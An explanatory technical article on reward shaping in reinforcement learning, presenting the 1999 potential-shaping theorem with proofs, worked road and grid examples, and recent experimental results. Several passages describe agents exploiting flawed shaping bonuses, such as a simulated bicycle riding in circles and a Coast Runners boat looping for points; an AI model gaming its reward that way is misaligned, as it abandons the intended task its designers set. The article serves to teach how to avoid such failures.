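# Which changes to a reward function preserve optimal policies under every possible dynamics, and why potential shaping is necessary

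## What does it mean for a change of reward to be harmless?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. The reward function assigns those rewards. People often change it to speed up learning or fix a flaw, and people who infer a reward function from someone's behaviour usually end up with an altered version of the true one. Some changes leave the best behaviour unchanged, while others alter it, sometimes absurdly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved the central theorem on the subject, which identifies the changes that preserve the best behaviour in every environment.

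### The model

The usual model of the agent's situation is a finite Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- a finite set of states s;
- a finite set of actions a;
- the dynamics T, which give the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward function R(s, a, s′), the number the agent receives for moving from s to s′ by action a;
- the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

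"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The reward function is defined for every triple (s, a, s′), including transitions that the dynamics make impossible.

For example, suppose a rider travels a road with three places: start, halfway and goal. At the first two, the rider can go ahead or turn back. Going ahead leads to the next place. Turning back leads from halfway to start, and at the start it leaves the rider in place. Every step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 10. The ride ends at the goal, with no further actions or rewards. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Each action here has a certain outcome, but outcomes could also be random. On a muddy road, going ahead might work with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the rider in place.

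A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows π. A rider who always goes ahead receives −1 and then 10, so the value of the start is −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. A rider who never reaches the goal receives −1 at every step forever, so the value is −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100.

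Write V\* and Q\* for the highest values that any policy can achieve. They satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q\*(s, a) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ max_a′ Q\*(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state. When γ is below 1, exactly one function Q\* solves the equation, and V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) in that state. On the road, going ahead has a value of 10 at halfway and 8.9 at the start. Turning back at either place gives a reward of −1 and returns the rider to the start, so its value is −1 + 0.99 × 8.9, or about 7.81.

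The optimal-policy set contains every policy that achieves V\* from every state. A policy is in the set exactly when, in each state, it puts all its probability on actions with the highest Q\*. If two actions tie, every mixture of them is also optimal. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) note in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. Leaving aside the goal, where the choice of action makes no difference, the road has no ties, so always going ahead is the only optimal policy.

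The policy ordering contains more information than the set of optimal policies because it ranks every policy by expected return. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ordering, because many learning algorithms are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy.

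### How a helpful bonus goes wrong

The most common reason to change a reward function is that the natural one gives rewards too rarely. Lu and colleagues give the example of a soccer game in which the player receives credit or punishment only after a goal, so the learner must work out which of many actions deserved it. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning. The standard remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way. The idea comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes teaching a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up.

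Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried this on a simulated bicycle. The agent had to learn to stay upright and to ride to a goal. A simple reward worked well for balancing alone. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a popular article in Danish, describes an agent that observed information such as the tilt of the bicycle and the angle of the handlebars, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. After about 500 falls, on average, it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

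In their first experiments on teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. The learning algorithm had not failed. On each lap, the bicycle headed towards the goal for part of the circle and earned the bonus, then headed away without a penalty, and it could repeat this indefinitely. Randløv and Alstrøm themselves remarked that their reward function rewarded this behaviour.

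*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 theorem, shows the flaw with a small numerical example. A bicycle moves along a row of states, and the step into the goal at the end earns a reward of 100. Every other step earns −1, and there is no discounting. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of those other steps that moves toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so each trip forward and back earns a total of 1. The number of trips is unlimited, so the total reward from going back and forth has no upper limit and can exceed the 100 for reaching the goal.

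Discounting does not rescue the design. Put the same bonus of 3 on the step from start to halfway in the three-place road, with γ still at 0.99:

| Place and action | Leads to | Reward | Q\* | Reward with bonus | Q\* with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, ahead | halfway | −1 | 8.90 | 2 | 50.75 |
| start, back | start | −1 | 7.81 | −1 | 49.25 |
| halfway, ahead | goal | 10 | 10.00 | 10 | 10.00 |
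| halfway, back | start | −1 | 7.81 | −1 | 49.25 |

A rider who shuttles between the first two places collects rewards of 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. Their discounted total from the start is (2 − 0.99)/(1 − 0.99²), or 50.75. At halfway, turning back is now worth almost five times as much as finishing. There is still only one optimal policy, but it never reaches the goal.

DeepMind (2020) described a later example of the pattern seen with the bicycle. An agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners was meant to finish the race as quickly as possible. Its designers also gave it a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, which made going in circles the optimal policy.

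### Harmless in one environment, or in all of them

Skalse and colleagues define a reward transformation as any map from reward functions to reward functions. One example is adding a shaping term F(s, a, s′), which turns R into R + F. Another is multiplying every reward by 2, which is harmless because it doubles the value of every policy and so keeps their ranking the same. Multiplying every reward by −1 is also a reward transformation, but it reverses the ranking, so the best policies become the worst.

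A change of reward is harmless here if it preserves the set of optimal policies, meaning that every policy that is optimal under the new reward is optimal under the old one, and vice versa. A designer who only wants a good result from training needs only the first half. The second half ensures that the change doesn't rule out any optimal policy.

This definition must also specify the dynamics. Suppose the road from start to halfway is one-way, so that a rider who turns back at halfway stays there, still receives a reward of −1, and can no longer shuttle. Only T has changed, and the reward function still includes the bonus. At halfway, going ahead is worth 10 and turning back 8.9. At the start, going ahead is worth 11.9 and turning back about 10.78. Always going ahead is therefore still the only optimal policy, as it was without the bonus. The bonus of 3 is harmless on this road, even though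 it changes the optimal policy on the two-way road.

The one-way road also shows that a change of reward can preserve the set of optimal policies but alter the ranking of the others. Without the bonus, every rider who never reaches the goal gets −100 from the start. With the bonus, a rider who goes to halfway and stays there forever gets 2 − 99 = −97, while one who never leaves the start still gets −100.

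One reason to require that a change be harmless under every possible T is that people often use reinforcement learning because they can't write down the dynamics of the task. They then can't check whether the agent could gain reward by going around a loop. Randløv and Alstrøm had programmed the equations of their bicycle themselves and still did not foresee that the agent would ride in circles. With a rule that depends only on the shaping term, they would have seen the risk without needing to know anything about the environment.

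The other reason is that a reward may be reused in a second environment, where a change that was harmless in the first can do a great deal of harm. A developer may learn a reward in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real machine, or may have training data from one environment and need behaviour in another. Skalse and colleagues discuss both cases.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, usually an expert's demonstrations. Much of its appeal is that the reward can be reused. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy copied from the expert is tied to the dynamics in which the expert acted. A reward can in principle be carried over to dynamics that nobody has demonstrated. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement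 Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) state this motivation more strongly, describing the reward, rather than the policy, as the most succinct and transferable description of a task. They also note the difficulty that many rewards share the same optimal policy.

That difficulty is the question of harmless changes from an observer's point of view. If a transformation keeps the set of optimal policies the same in some environment, an observer cannot tell which of the two rewards an optimal expert there has, however long they watch. For example, someone who watches a perfect rider on the one-way road cannot tell whether the rider's reward includes the bonus of 3. If the observer guesses that it does and trains an agent with that reward on the two-way road, the agent will learn to shuttle.

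Real experts are not perfectly optimal, and much of the theory assumes a noisier demonstrator, the maximum causal entropy policy. This policy maximises expected reward plus a bonus for the randomness (entropy) of its action choice at each step. It takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q_soft(s, a)). Q_soft is a version of Q\* in which the plain maximum in the Bellman equation is replaced by a smoothed maximum that takes account of all the actions. The parameter β sets the weight of reward relative to entropy, so a larger β makes the behaviour less random. Such a demonstrator takes every action sometimes and better actions more often, so its action frequencies show how much better one action is than another, whereas an optimal expert's behaviour shows only which actions are optimal.

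### The 1999 result

Ng and colleagues asked which shaping terms are safe when nobody has any knowledge of the dynamics or of the original reward. Their answer uses a potential, which is any function Φ that gives each state a number. If the shaping term has the form

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

then R + F has the same optimal policies as R, for every T and every R. This is potential shaping. Klassen repairs the row of states this way: the potential rises by 3 with each step up to the last state before the goal, so a step forward earns 3 and a step back now costs an extra 3, and the profit from going back and forth disappears. The safe direction has a forerunner, since the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is safe as well, a fact long familiar from utility theory. The 1999 paper's more surprising half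 is the converse. If F is not a difference of potentials, then there are some dynamics and some original reward for which adding F leads to suboptimal behaviour, and only further assumptions about the MDP can exclude that outcome. A shaping term of another form may still do no damage in a particular environment, as the bonus of 3 does none on the one-way road.

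## Why does potential shaping leave optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics?

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. The agent gains γΦ(s′) when it enters s′ and loses Φ(s′) when it leaves one step later. Because the later loss is discounted by γ, the two amounts cancel exactly.

Consider an example with three states named s, m and z. The agent starts at s and can go to z directly or through m. The state z is absorbing, so the agent can never leave it. Let γ = 0.9 and Φ(m) = 10, with a potential of 0 at s and z. Moving from s to m gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Moving from m to z gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, but one step later, so the detour's discounted total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. The direct route also totals 0. If the agent instead stays in m forever, it receives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at each step, for a discounted total of −9, which cancels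 the 9 it received on entering.

### Adding up the shaping rewards along a path

The same cancellation happens on any path s₀, s₁, s₂, … in any environment. Over the first n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), for t from 0 to n − 1.

Every potential between the two ends appears twice, as +γᵗΦ(sₜ) in the step that enters sₜ and as −γᵗΦ(sₜ) in the step that leaves it. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, and with γ below 1 the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. The total is therefore −Φ(s₀). (Tasks that stop after finitely many steps need an extra condition on the final state.)

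The agent's policy has no influence on where it starts. Averaging over all the paths that a policy π might produce gives

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s),

where the prime marks values under the shaped reward. From any given state, all policies lose the same amount, so the best ones are still the best. The dynamics determine how likely each path is, but since the shaping total is identical on every path, those probabilities make no difference.

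### Subtracting the potential from the Bellman equation

A second proof works with the optimal values directly, and Klassen sets it out in his slides on the 1999 paper. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman optimality equation, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_a′ (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Φ(s) can move inside the sum because the probabilities add up to 1, and Φ(s′) can move inside the maximum because it doesn't depend on the next action a′. If we write Q′(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line above becomes the Bellman optimality equation for the reward R + F. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q′ must be the optimal action-value function under the shaped reward.

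So in each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount. The best action stays best, and actions that tied still tie. The proof works for any R and uses only one fact about T, which is true of all dynamics: the probabilities of the next states add up to 1.

Suppose that in the small example, going straight from s to z earns an original reward of 5, going from s to m earns 0, and going from m to z earns 5. The detour through m is then worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, less than the direct route. With shaping, the step into m gives an immediate reward of 9, more than the 5 from going straight to z. But the step out of m now gives 5 − 10 = −5, so the detour is still worth 9 − 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

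### Scaling and constant shifts

Like doubling, scaling the reward by any positive constant c preserves optimal policies because it multiplies every policy's value by c. A developer can combine scaling with potential shaping by replacing R with cR + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding a constant k to every reward is a case of potential shaping rather than a third kind of safe change. If every state has the potential Φ = −k/(1 − γ), then γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = k on every step. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out this equivalence in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, the potential is −10 everywhere and every value rises by 10, which is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …. The constant must be added on every step forever, including in absorbing states such as z. If the rewards stop at the goal, a constant bonus can make it better to delay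 reaching it. The formula also fails at γ = 1, where a constant potential produces no shaping reward.

### What shaping preserves

Since V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s) for every policy π, shaping preserves the whole policy ordering. It also preserves the differences in value between policies. If a policy has a value 0.5 below the optimum under R + F, it is also 0.5 below the optimum under R, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

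| Quantity | After potential shaping | After scaling by c > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-policy set and policy ordering | same | same |
| Shortfall of a policy, V\*(s) − V^π(s) | same | c times as large |
| Advantage of an action, Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) | same | c times as large |
| Value of a policy, V^π(s) | lower by Φ(s) | c times as large |
| Difference in value between two states | changes unless their potentials are equal | c times as large |
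| Reward for a single step | changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | c times as large |

Shaping also leaves the maximum causal entropy policy unchanged, because subtracting Φ(s) from every Q_soft(s, a) in a state multiplies all the action weights there by the same factor. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant c does change this policy. It has the same effect as multiplying β by c, so a larger c makes the behaviour less random.

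Setting Φ = V\* makes the optimal value under the shaped reward zero in every state. The expected shaped reward of an action is then Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would act optimally. On the three-place road from the previous section, going ahead would earn exactly 0 at both places, while turning back would earn about −1.09 at the start and −2.19 at halfway.

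Anyone who knows V\* has already solved the task, so designers have to approximate it. Klassen describes a grid world that Ng and colleagues used, in which each step gave a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential was minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, which is a rough estimate of V\*. A poor estimate is as safe as a good one. If the dynamics change, the old V\* is also still a safe potential, but it may no longer be helpful.

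### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics, where the energy needed to move an object in a gravitational field depends on where it starts and ends, not on the route. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) turns this resemblance into a formal theory. It treats states as points in a graph and possible transitions as arrows between them. In ordinary calculus on graphs, the gradient of Φ along an arrow from s to s′ is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The paper adds the discount factor and defines the gradient as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping term.

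The discounted return then corresponds to a line integral, which adds up a quantity along a path. The telescoping sum becomes a version of the calculus theorem that the line integral of a gradient depends only on the ends of the path. An infinite path has a start but no other end, so the sum depends only on the starting state.

Jenner and colleagues call a reward function conservative if all infinite paths from the same state have the same return. They prove that every such function is the gradient of a bounded potential. To see why, let −Φ(s) be the return shared by all paths from s. A path that begins by taking action a from s to s′ has return F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′). This must equal −Φ(s), so F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

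A hiker who returns to the starting point has gained no height, but with discounting, the shaping rewards around a loop need not add up to zero. Bahrpeyma warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. A loop of L steps that begins and ends at m gives (γᴸ − 1)Φ(m). Suppose the agent in the small example could also step back from m to s, and that Φ(m) were −10 instead of 10. Each loop from m to s and back would then earn 10 − 0.9 × 9 = 1.9. Unlike in the bicycle problem, though, looping never gives one policy an advantage over another. An agent at m that circles forever collects 1.9/(1 − 0.81) = 10, and one that leaves for z immediately also collects 10.

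### Shaping as a first guess

These results don't imply that shaping makes an agent learn faster. Its effect on learning can be described exactly for Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, Q-learning moves that estimate a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′). *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two such learners. One receives shaping rewards and starts with the estimates Q₀(s, a), while the other receives no shaping rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

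Given the same experiences, both learners make the same corrections at every step. Suppose that before some step the unshaped learner's estimates are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. The shaped learner adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. The unshaped learner has an extra γΦ(s′) in its estimate of the future and an extra Φ(s) in the estimate it is correcting. The errors are therefore equal, and the difference between the learners' estimates stays at Φ. In the small example, if the shaped learner's estimates all start at 0, its first step into m gives it a target of 9, all of it from the shaping reward. The unshaped learner gets the same target from its initial estimate of 10 for the actions at m.

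The two learners also behave identically if they choose actions using only the differences between estimates within a state. Such rules include always taking the action with the highest estimate, usually taking it but occasionally acting at random (the ε-greedy rule), and choosing with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ). Both learners must use the same learning rate α. Wiewiora extends the result to several related algorithms. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the result holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate changes others too.

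For a learner with a table, then, a potential is a first guess at the values, which experience gradually corrects. A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks with a goal, where a learner whose estimates start too low may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first reach the goal. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial time. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) also attributes the practical success of shaping to optimistic or pessimistic starting values, because in the tabular case its measure of how efficiently ε-greedy learners explore is the same with and without shaping.

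Constant shifts fit the same pattern. According to *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022), adding a positive constant to every reward works like starting a neural network's value estimates lower, and makes the agent stick to actions it has already tried. The formula Φ = −k/(1 − γ) suggests this too, since it gives a negative potential when k is positive.

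Even Φ = V\* can fail if the starting estimates don't suit it. In Müller and Kudenko's test on a 25-by-25 grid, Q-learning with this potential converged quickly when all estimates started at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1. Optimal actions earn a shaped reward of exactly 0 here, so with estimates of 1, even a good action turns out worse than estimated, and the agent has to try everything. With estimates of −1, a mediocre action that the agent tries first can look better than all the untried ones. Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential of every non-terminal state by a constant chosen to match the starting estimates.

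Potential shaping can penalize small improvements. With γ = 0.9, a step from a state with potential 10 to one with potential 11 receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. Such penalties cancel out over a whole path, but early in training they can lead the learner to favor worse actions.

### The same optimum, but different learning

Two studies from late 2026 tested shaping with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains neural networks. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) simulated a trading game with a known mathematical solution, so they could use the optimal value function itself as the potential (ignoring a cap on trading speed). The expected shaped reward was then a penalty that grew with the square of the distance from the optimal trading speed. Despite this clear signal, the average payoff across five pairs of training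 runs rose by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and two of the five pairs got worse. Shaping also increased the standard deviation of the reward per step by about 75%. Five pairs are too few to rule out a real benefit, but the improvement was not reliable.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, ran a larger test of 160 training runs. Their agent had to reach a goal across a 9-by-9 grid by passing through a single opening in either a wall or a line of lava. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agent had no memory and saw only a square of 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells. The discount factor was 0.99, and each run lasted 3 million steps.

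The researchers compared four rewards: the task reward alone, a potential based on the straight-line distance to the goal, a potential based on the shortest walkable path, and a naive bonus that rewarded reductions in straight-line distance but did not penalize increases. The two potentials preserve optimal policies up to a small remainder, because episodes stopped after 324 steps and 0.99³²⁴ is about 0.04. The table gives the average success rate over training, and each number is based on ten runs.

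| Obstacle and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | Naive bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | – |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | – |

None of the 20 agents with the naive bonus learned the task, and they went round in loops like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle. The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task, where the unshaped agent's main difficulty was finding the opening, but the evidence was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential gave no clear benefit in any setting. In the wall task with the smaller view, it slowed learning (p = 0.002), even though it left the ranking of policies essentially unchanged.

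Shaping also made the agents die more often at first. With the larger view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. Both potentials were negative before the end of an episode and zero at the end, so dying raised the potential to zero in one step. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward gave about 0.12. Over a full episode, the discounted shaping total is the same for dying as for reaching the goal, so dying never becomes the better policy, but an untrained agent has not yet learned this.

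The low score of 0.65 in the last row comes largely from three of the ten runs, which got stuck in loops and never learned. In those runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than episodes that reached the goal, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward a negative potential gives for standing still. They shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, but two of ten new runs still never learned. They suggest that an agent with such a small view may be unable to estimate the shaped values, which depend on its position in the whole grid, but they have not tested this.

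## Why can no other added reward give the same guarantee?

Potential shaping is safe in every environment and with every original reward. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that no other shaping term is safe in this sense. With its quantifiers spelled out, the theorem is:

> If F does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then there are dynamics T and an original reward R for which no policy that is optimal under R + F is optimal under R.

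The discount factor must be below 1, and the agent must have at least two actions, since an agent with only one has nothing to choose. The designer must also commit to F before T and R are chosen. An F that depends on R can be safe without being potential shaping. For example, adding a copy of R doubles every reward, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

An added reward F that is not potential-based can change which policies are optimal. In the example with a direct route from s to z and a detour through m, with γ = 0.9, suppose a designer keeps the reward of 9 for entering m but drops the penalty of 10 for leaving it. Let the original reward R be 4.5 for going directly from s to z and 0 for every other step. Under R, the direct route has a return of 4.5 and the detour has a return of 0, so every optimal policy goes straight to z. Adding F raises the detour's return to 9 and leaves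 the direct route's at 4.5, so every optimal policy under R + F goes through m.

Any original reward strictly between 0 and 9 for the direct route gives the same reversal; 4.5 is the midpoint. An agent that optimizes the shaped reward loses the direct route's entire original reward, so a reward of 8.9 means a loss of 8.9. At exactly 9, the two routes tie under R + F, and the policy that goes straight to z is optimal under both rewards. Above 9, the direct route remains optimal despite the bonus.

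The theorem shows that for some T and R, no policy is optimal under both R and R + F. This is stronger than showing that F changes the set of optimal policies for some T and R. Weakening the requirement therefore allows no additional shaping terms, whether a designer asks only that every policy optimal under R + F also be optimal under R, or only that at least one policy be optimal under both.

Lu and colleagues prove a version for games with several players and model their argument on the 1999 proof. The next three subsections follow their proof, with an extra step for rewards that depend on the action and a correction for rewards that continue at the final state.

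### A bonus for the action itself

The potential shaping term depends on s and s′ but not on the action that leads from one to the other. Suppose F does depend on it, and pays Δ more for action a than for action b on the same step:

F(s, a, s′) − F(s, b, s′) = Δ > 0.

Suppose every action in s leads to s′ with certainty. Let R be Δ/2 for b, 0 for a, and a large penalty for any other action in s. The future is the same after a or b, so only their immediate rewards matter. Under R, b is better by Δ/2, but adding F raises a's reward by Δ relative to b's, which makes a better by Δ/2.

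On the three-place road, for instance, a designer might add a reward of 1 for choosing to go ahead, wherever the rider ends up. Suppose a locked gate stands after halfway, so that both actions leave the rider at halfway, and pushing against the gate has an original reward of −0.5. Under the original reward, the best policy is to leave the gate alone. With the bonus, pushing gives a total reward of 0.5 per step, so the best policy is to push forever.

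A safe F must therefore give the same reward for every action that leads from s to s′, so we can write it as F(s, s′).

### Comparing two routes of the same length

Parr explains the remaining condition using loops. Without discounting, an agent can't gain by going in circles if the shaping rewards around every loop add up to zero, and he notes that a generalization of this condition is both necessary and sufficient. With discounting, the condition is that any two routes with the same start, end and number of steps have the same total discounted shaping reward. Potential shaping meets it because that total telescopes to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

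Two steps are enough for a test. Pick any state z as a fixed reference point. One route goes from s to s′ and then to z. The other goes from s to z at once and spends the second step there. The difference between their shaping totals is

D(s, s′) = F(s, s′) + γF(s′, z) − F(s, z) − γF(z, z).

In the example, the bonus of 9 without a charge for leaving gives D(s, m) = 9 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 9. With the charge restored, D(s, m) = 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

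F is potential shaping exactly when D is zero for every pair of states. If F is potential shaping, the telescoping sum makes D zero. For the other direction, define

Φ(s) = −F(s, z) − γF(z, z)/(1 − γ).

This is minus the total shaping reward for going from s to z and staying there forever. Substituting it into the potential shaping formula gives

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = F(s, z) + γF(z, z) − γF(s′, z) = F(s, s′) − D(s, s′).

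If D is zero everywhere, F is the potential shaping term for this Φ. Otherwise, F is the sum of that shaping term and D. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so adding F to a reward has the same effect on optimal policies as adding D alone.

Jenner and colleagues generalize the two-route test. They call a pair of two-step routes with the same start and end a diamond, and the difference between the rewards along the two routes its curl, after the quantity in vector calculus that measures how much a field circulates. Assuming that any two steps out of the same state can continue to a common third state, they prove that a reward with zero curl on every diamond gives all infinite paths from a state the same return, which makes it potential shaping. Their proof fills the space between two infinite paths with diamonds. The discounted curls add up to the difference between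 the two returns, apart from a boundary term that shrinks to zero. When every transition is possible, it is enough to check the diamonds that use the reference state z.

The condition greatly restricts F. With three states and two actions, F has 18 entries, one for each combination of state, action and next state. To get the guarantee, a designer can choose only the potentials of the three states, which determine all 18 entries.

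### An environment for every failure

Suppose D(s, s′) is not zero for some pair of states, and write D for its value. The state s′ can't be z, because D(s, z) is always zero. Now build an environment as follows:

- In s, one action leads to s′ and every other action leads to z.
- In every other state, all actions lead to z.
- R pays D/2 for the direct step from s to z and 0 for every other step.

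Since F and D have the same effect on optimal policies, we can calculate with D, which is zero for any step into z. If s, s′ and z are three different states, the direct route is worth D/2 under R and the detour is worth 0. After shaping, the direct route is still worth D/2, but the detour is worth D. When D is positive, the agent should go directly under R but take the detour under the shaped reward. When D is negative, the direct route's reward of D/2 is also negative, so the agent should take the detour under R but go directly under the shaped reward.

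The same environment also covers the cases in which two of the states coincide, but the choice then involves a loop. If s′ is s, the detour leads back to s, where the agent faces the same choice again, so it either stays at s forever or leaves for z. If s is z, the agent either stays at z forever or alternates between z and s′. The direct step is then staying at z, so the agent receives D/2 from R each time it stays.

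| Case | Choice | Advantage of the first option under R | Advantage after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different states | go through s′, or go straight to z | −D/2 | D/2 |
| s′ = s | stay at s forever, or go to z | −D/2 | D(1 + γ)/(2(1 − γ)) |
| s = z | shuttle between z and s′, or stay at z | −D/(2(1 − γ)) | D/(2(1 + γ)) |

In each row, one of the two advantages is positive and the other is negative, so the option that is best before shaping is never best afterwards. This proves the theorem.

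The last row describes the rider who shuttled on the three-place road, where the designer gave a bonus of 3 for each step from start to halfway, with γ = 0.99. With the start as the reference state, D(start, halfway) is 3. A rider who shuttles forever collects 3/(1 − 0.99²), or about 150.75, in bonuses. The recipe above produces a reversal if we make the goal unreachable, so that halfway always leads back to the start, and replace the road's original rewards with 1.5 for every step of staying at the start. Staying is then worth 150 in total. Shuttling is worth nothing before the bonus and about 150.75 after it, so the bonus makes shuttling better than staying by only about 0.75.

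Lu and colleagues use the three-state environment, with s₃ as the reference state and Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃). They set the reward for the direct step to half of F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃), which is D without its last term. This works if F(s₃, s₃) is zero. But the agent in their environment stays at s₃ forever, and a general F may keep adding reward there.

A constant bonus of 1 on every step is potential shaping, so it is safe, but a test without the last term, −γF(z, z), would wrongly classify it as unsafe. With γ = 0.9, the shorter expression gives 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9. Lu and colleagues' environment would give a reward of 0.45 for the direct step, and the bonus would add 10 to both routes, leaving the best route unchanged. Including the last term subtracts the remaining 0.9 and makes D zero.

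### Two flawed bonuses under the test

D is what remains of F after subtracting the potential shaping part, so it also shows where a faulty bonus departs from potential shaping. Suppose a designer rewards the agent for each reduction in its distance to a goal but doesn't penalize it for moving away, the mistake that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle go in circles. Let γ = 0.99 and let the goal be the reference state, with no bonus for staying there. The potential in the formula above is then minus the distance to the goal.

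For a step from distance 10 to distance 9, the designer adds a reward of 1, while potential shaping would add −0.99 × 9 + 10 = 1.09, so D is −0.09. For a step from distance 10 to distance 11, the designer adds 0, while potential shaping would add −0.99 × 11 + 10 = −0.89, so D is 0.89. The error is about ten times as large on the step away from the goal, where the designer left out the penalty.

A less obvious mistake is to subtract Φ(s) but forget the discount factor on Φ(s′). Parr remarks that people who use potentials in practice sometimes omit it, so they add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward instead of the potential-shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The difference is an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) each time the agent enters a state s′. When γ is close to 1 this extra reward is small, but the agent can collect it at every step.

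Suppose an agent is at a distance of 10 from the goal, where its potential is −10, and can either stay forever or move to the goal in one step. The goal has potential 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, correct potential shaping adds a reward of 10 for moving. It also adds −0.99 × 10 + 10 = 0.1 for each step of staying, for a discounted total of 10, so neither choice gains an advantage. If the shaping term omits the discount factor, moving still earns an extra 10, but staying earns nothing extra. If the original reward includes only a penalty of 5 for entering the goal, the agent should stay, but the faulty shaping term makes it move.

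A designer who wants the agent to reach the goal may never notice this error, because it only strengthens an existing incentive. The error does harm when the agent should avoid a high-potential state or pass through it quickly. Restoring γ removes this risk and has no downside.

### A shorter argument

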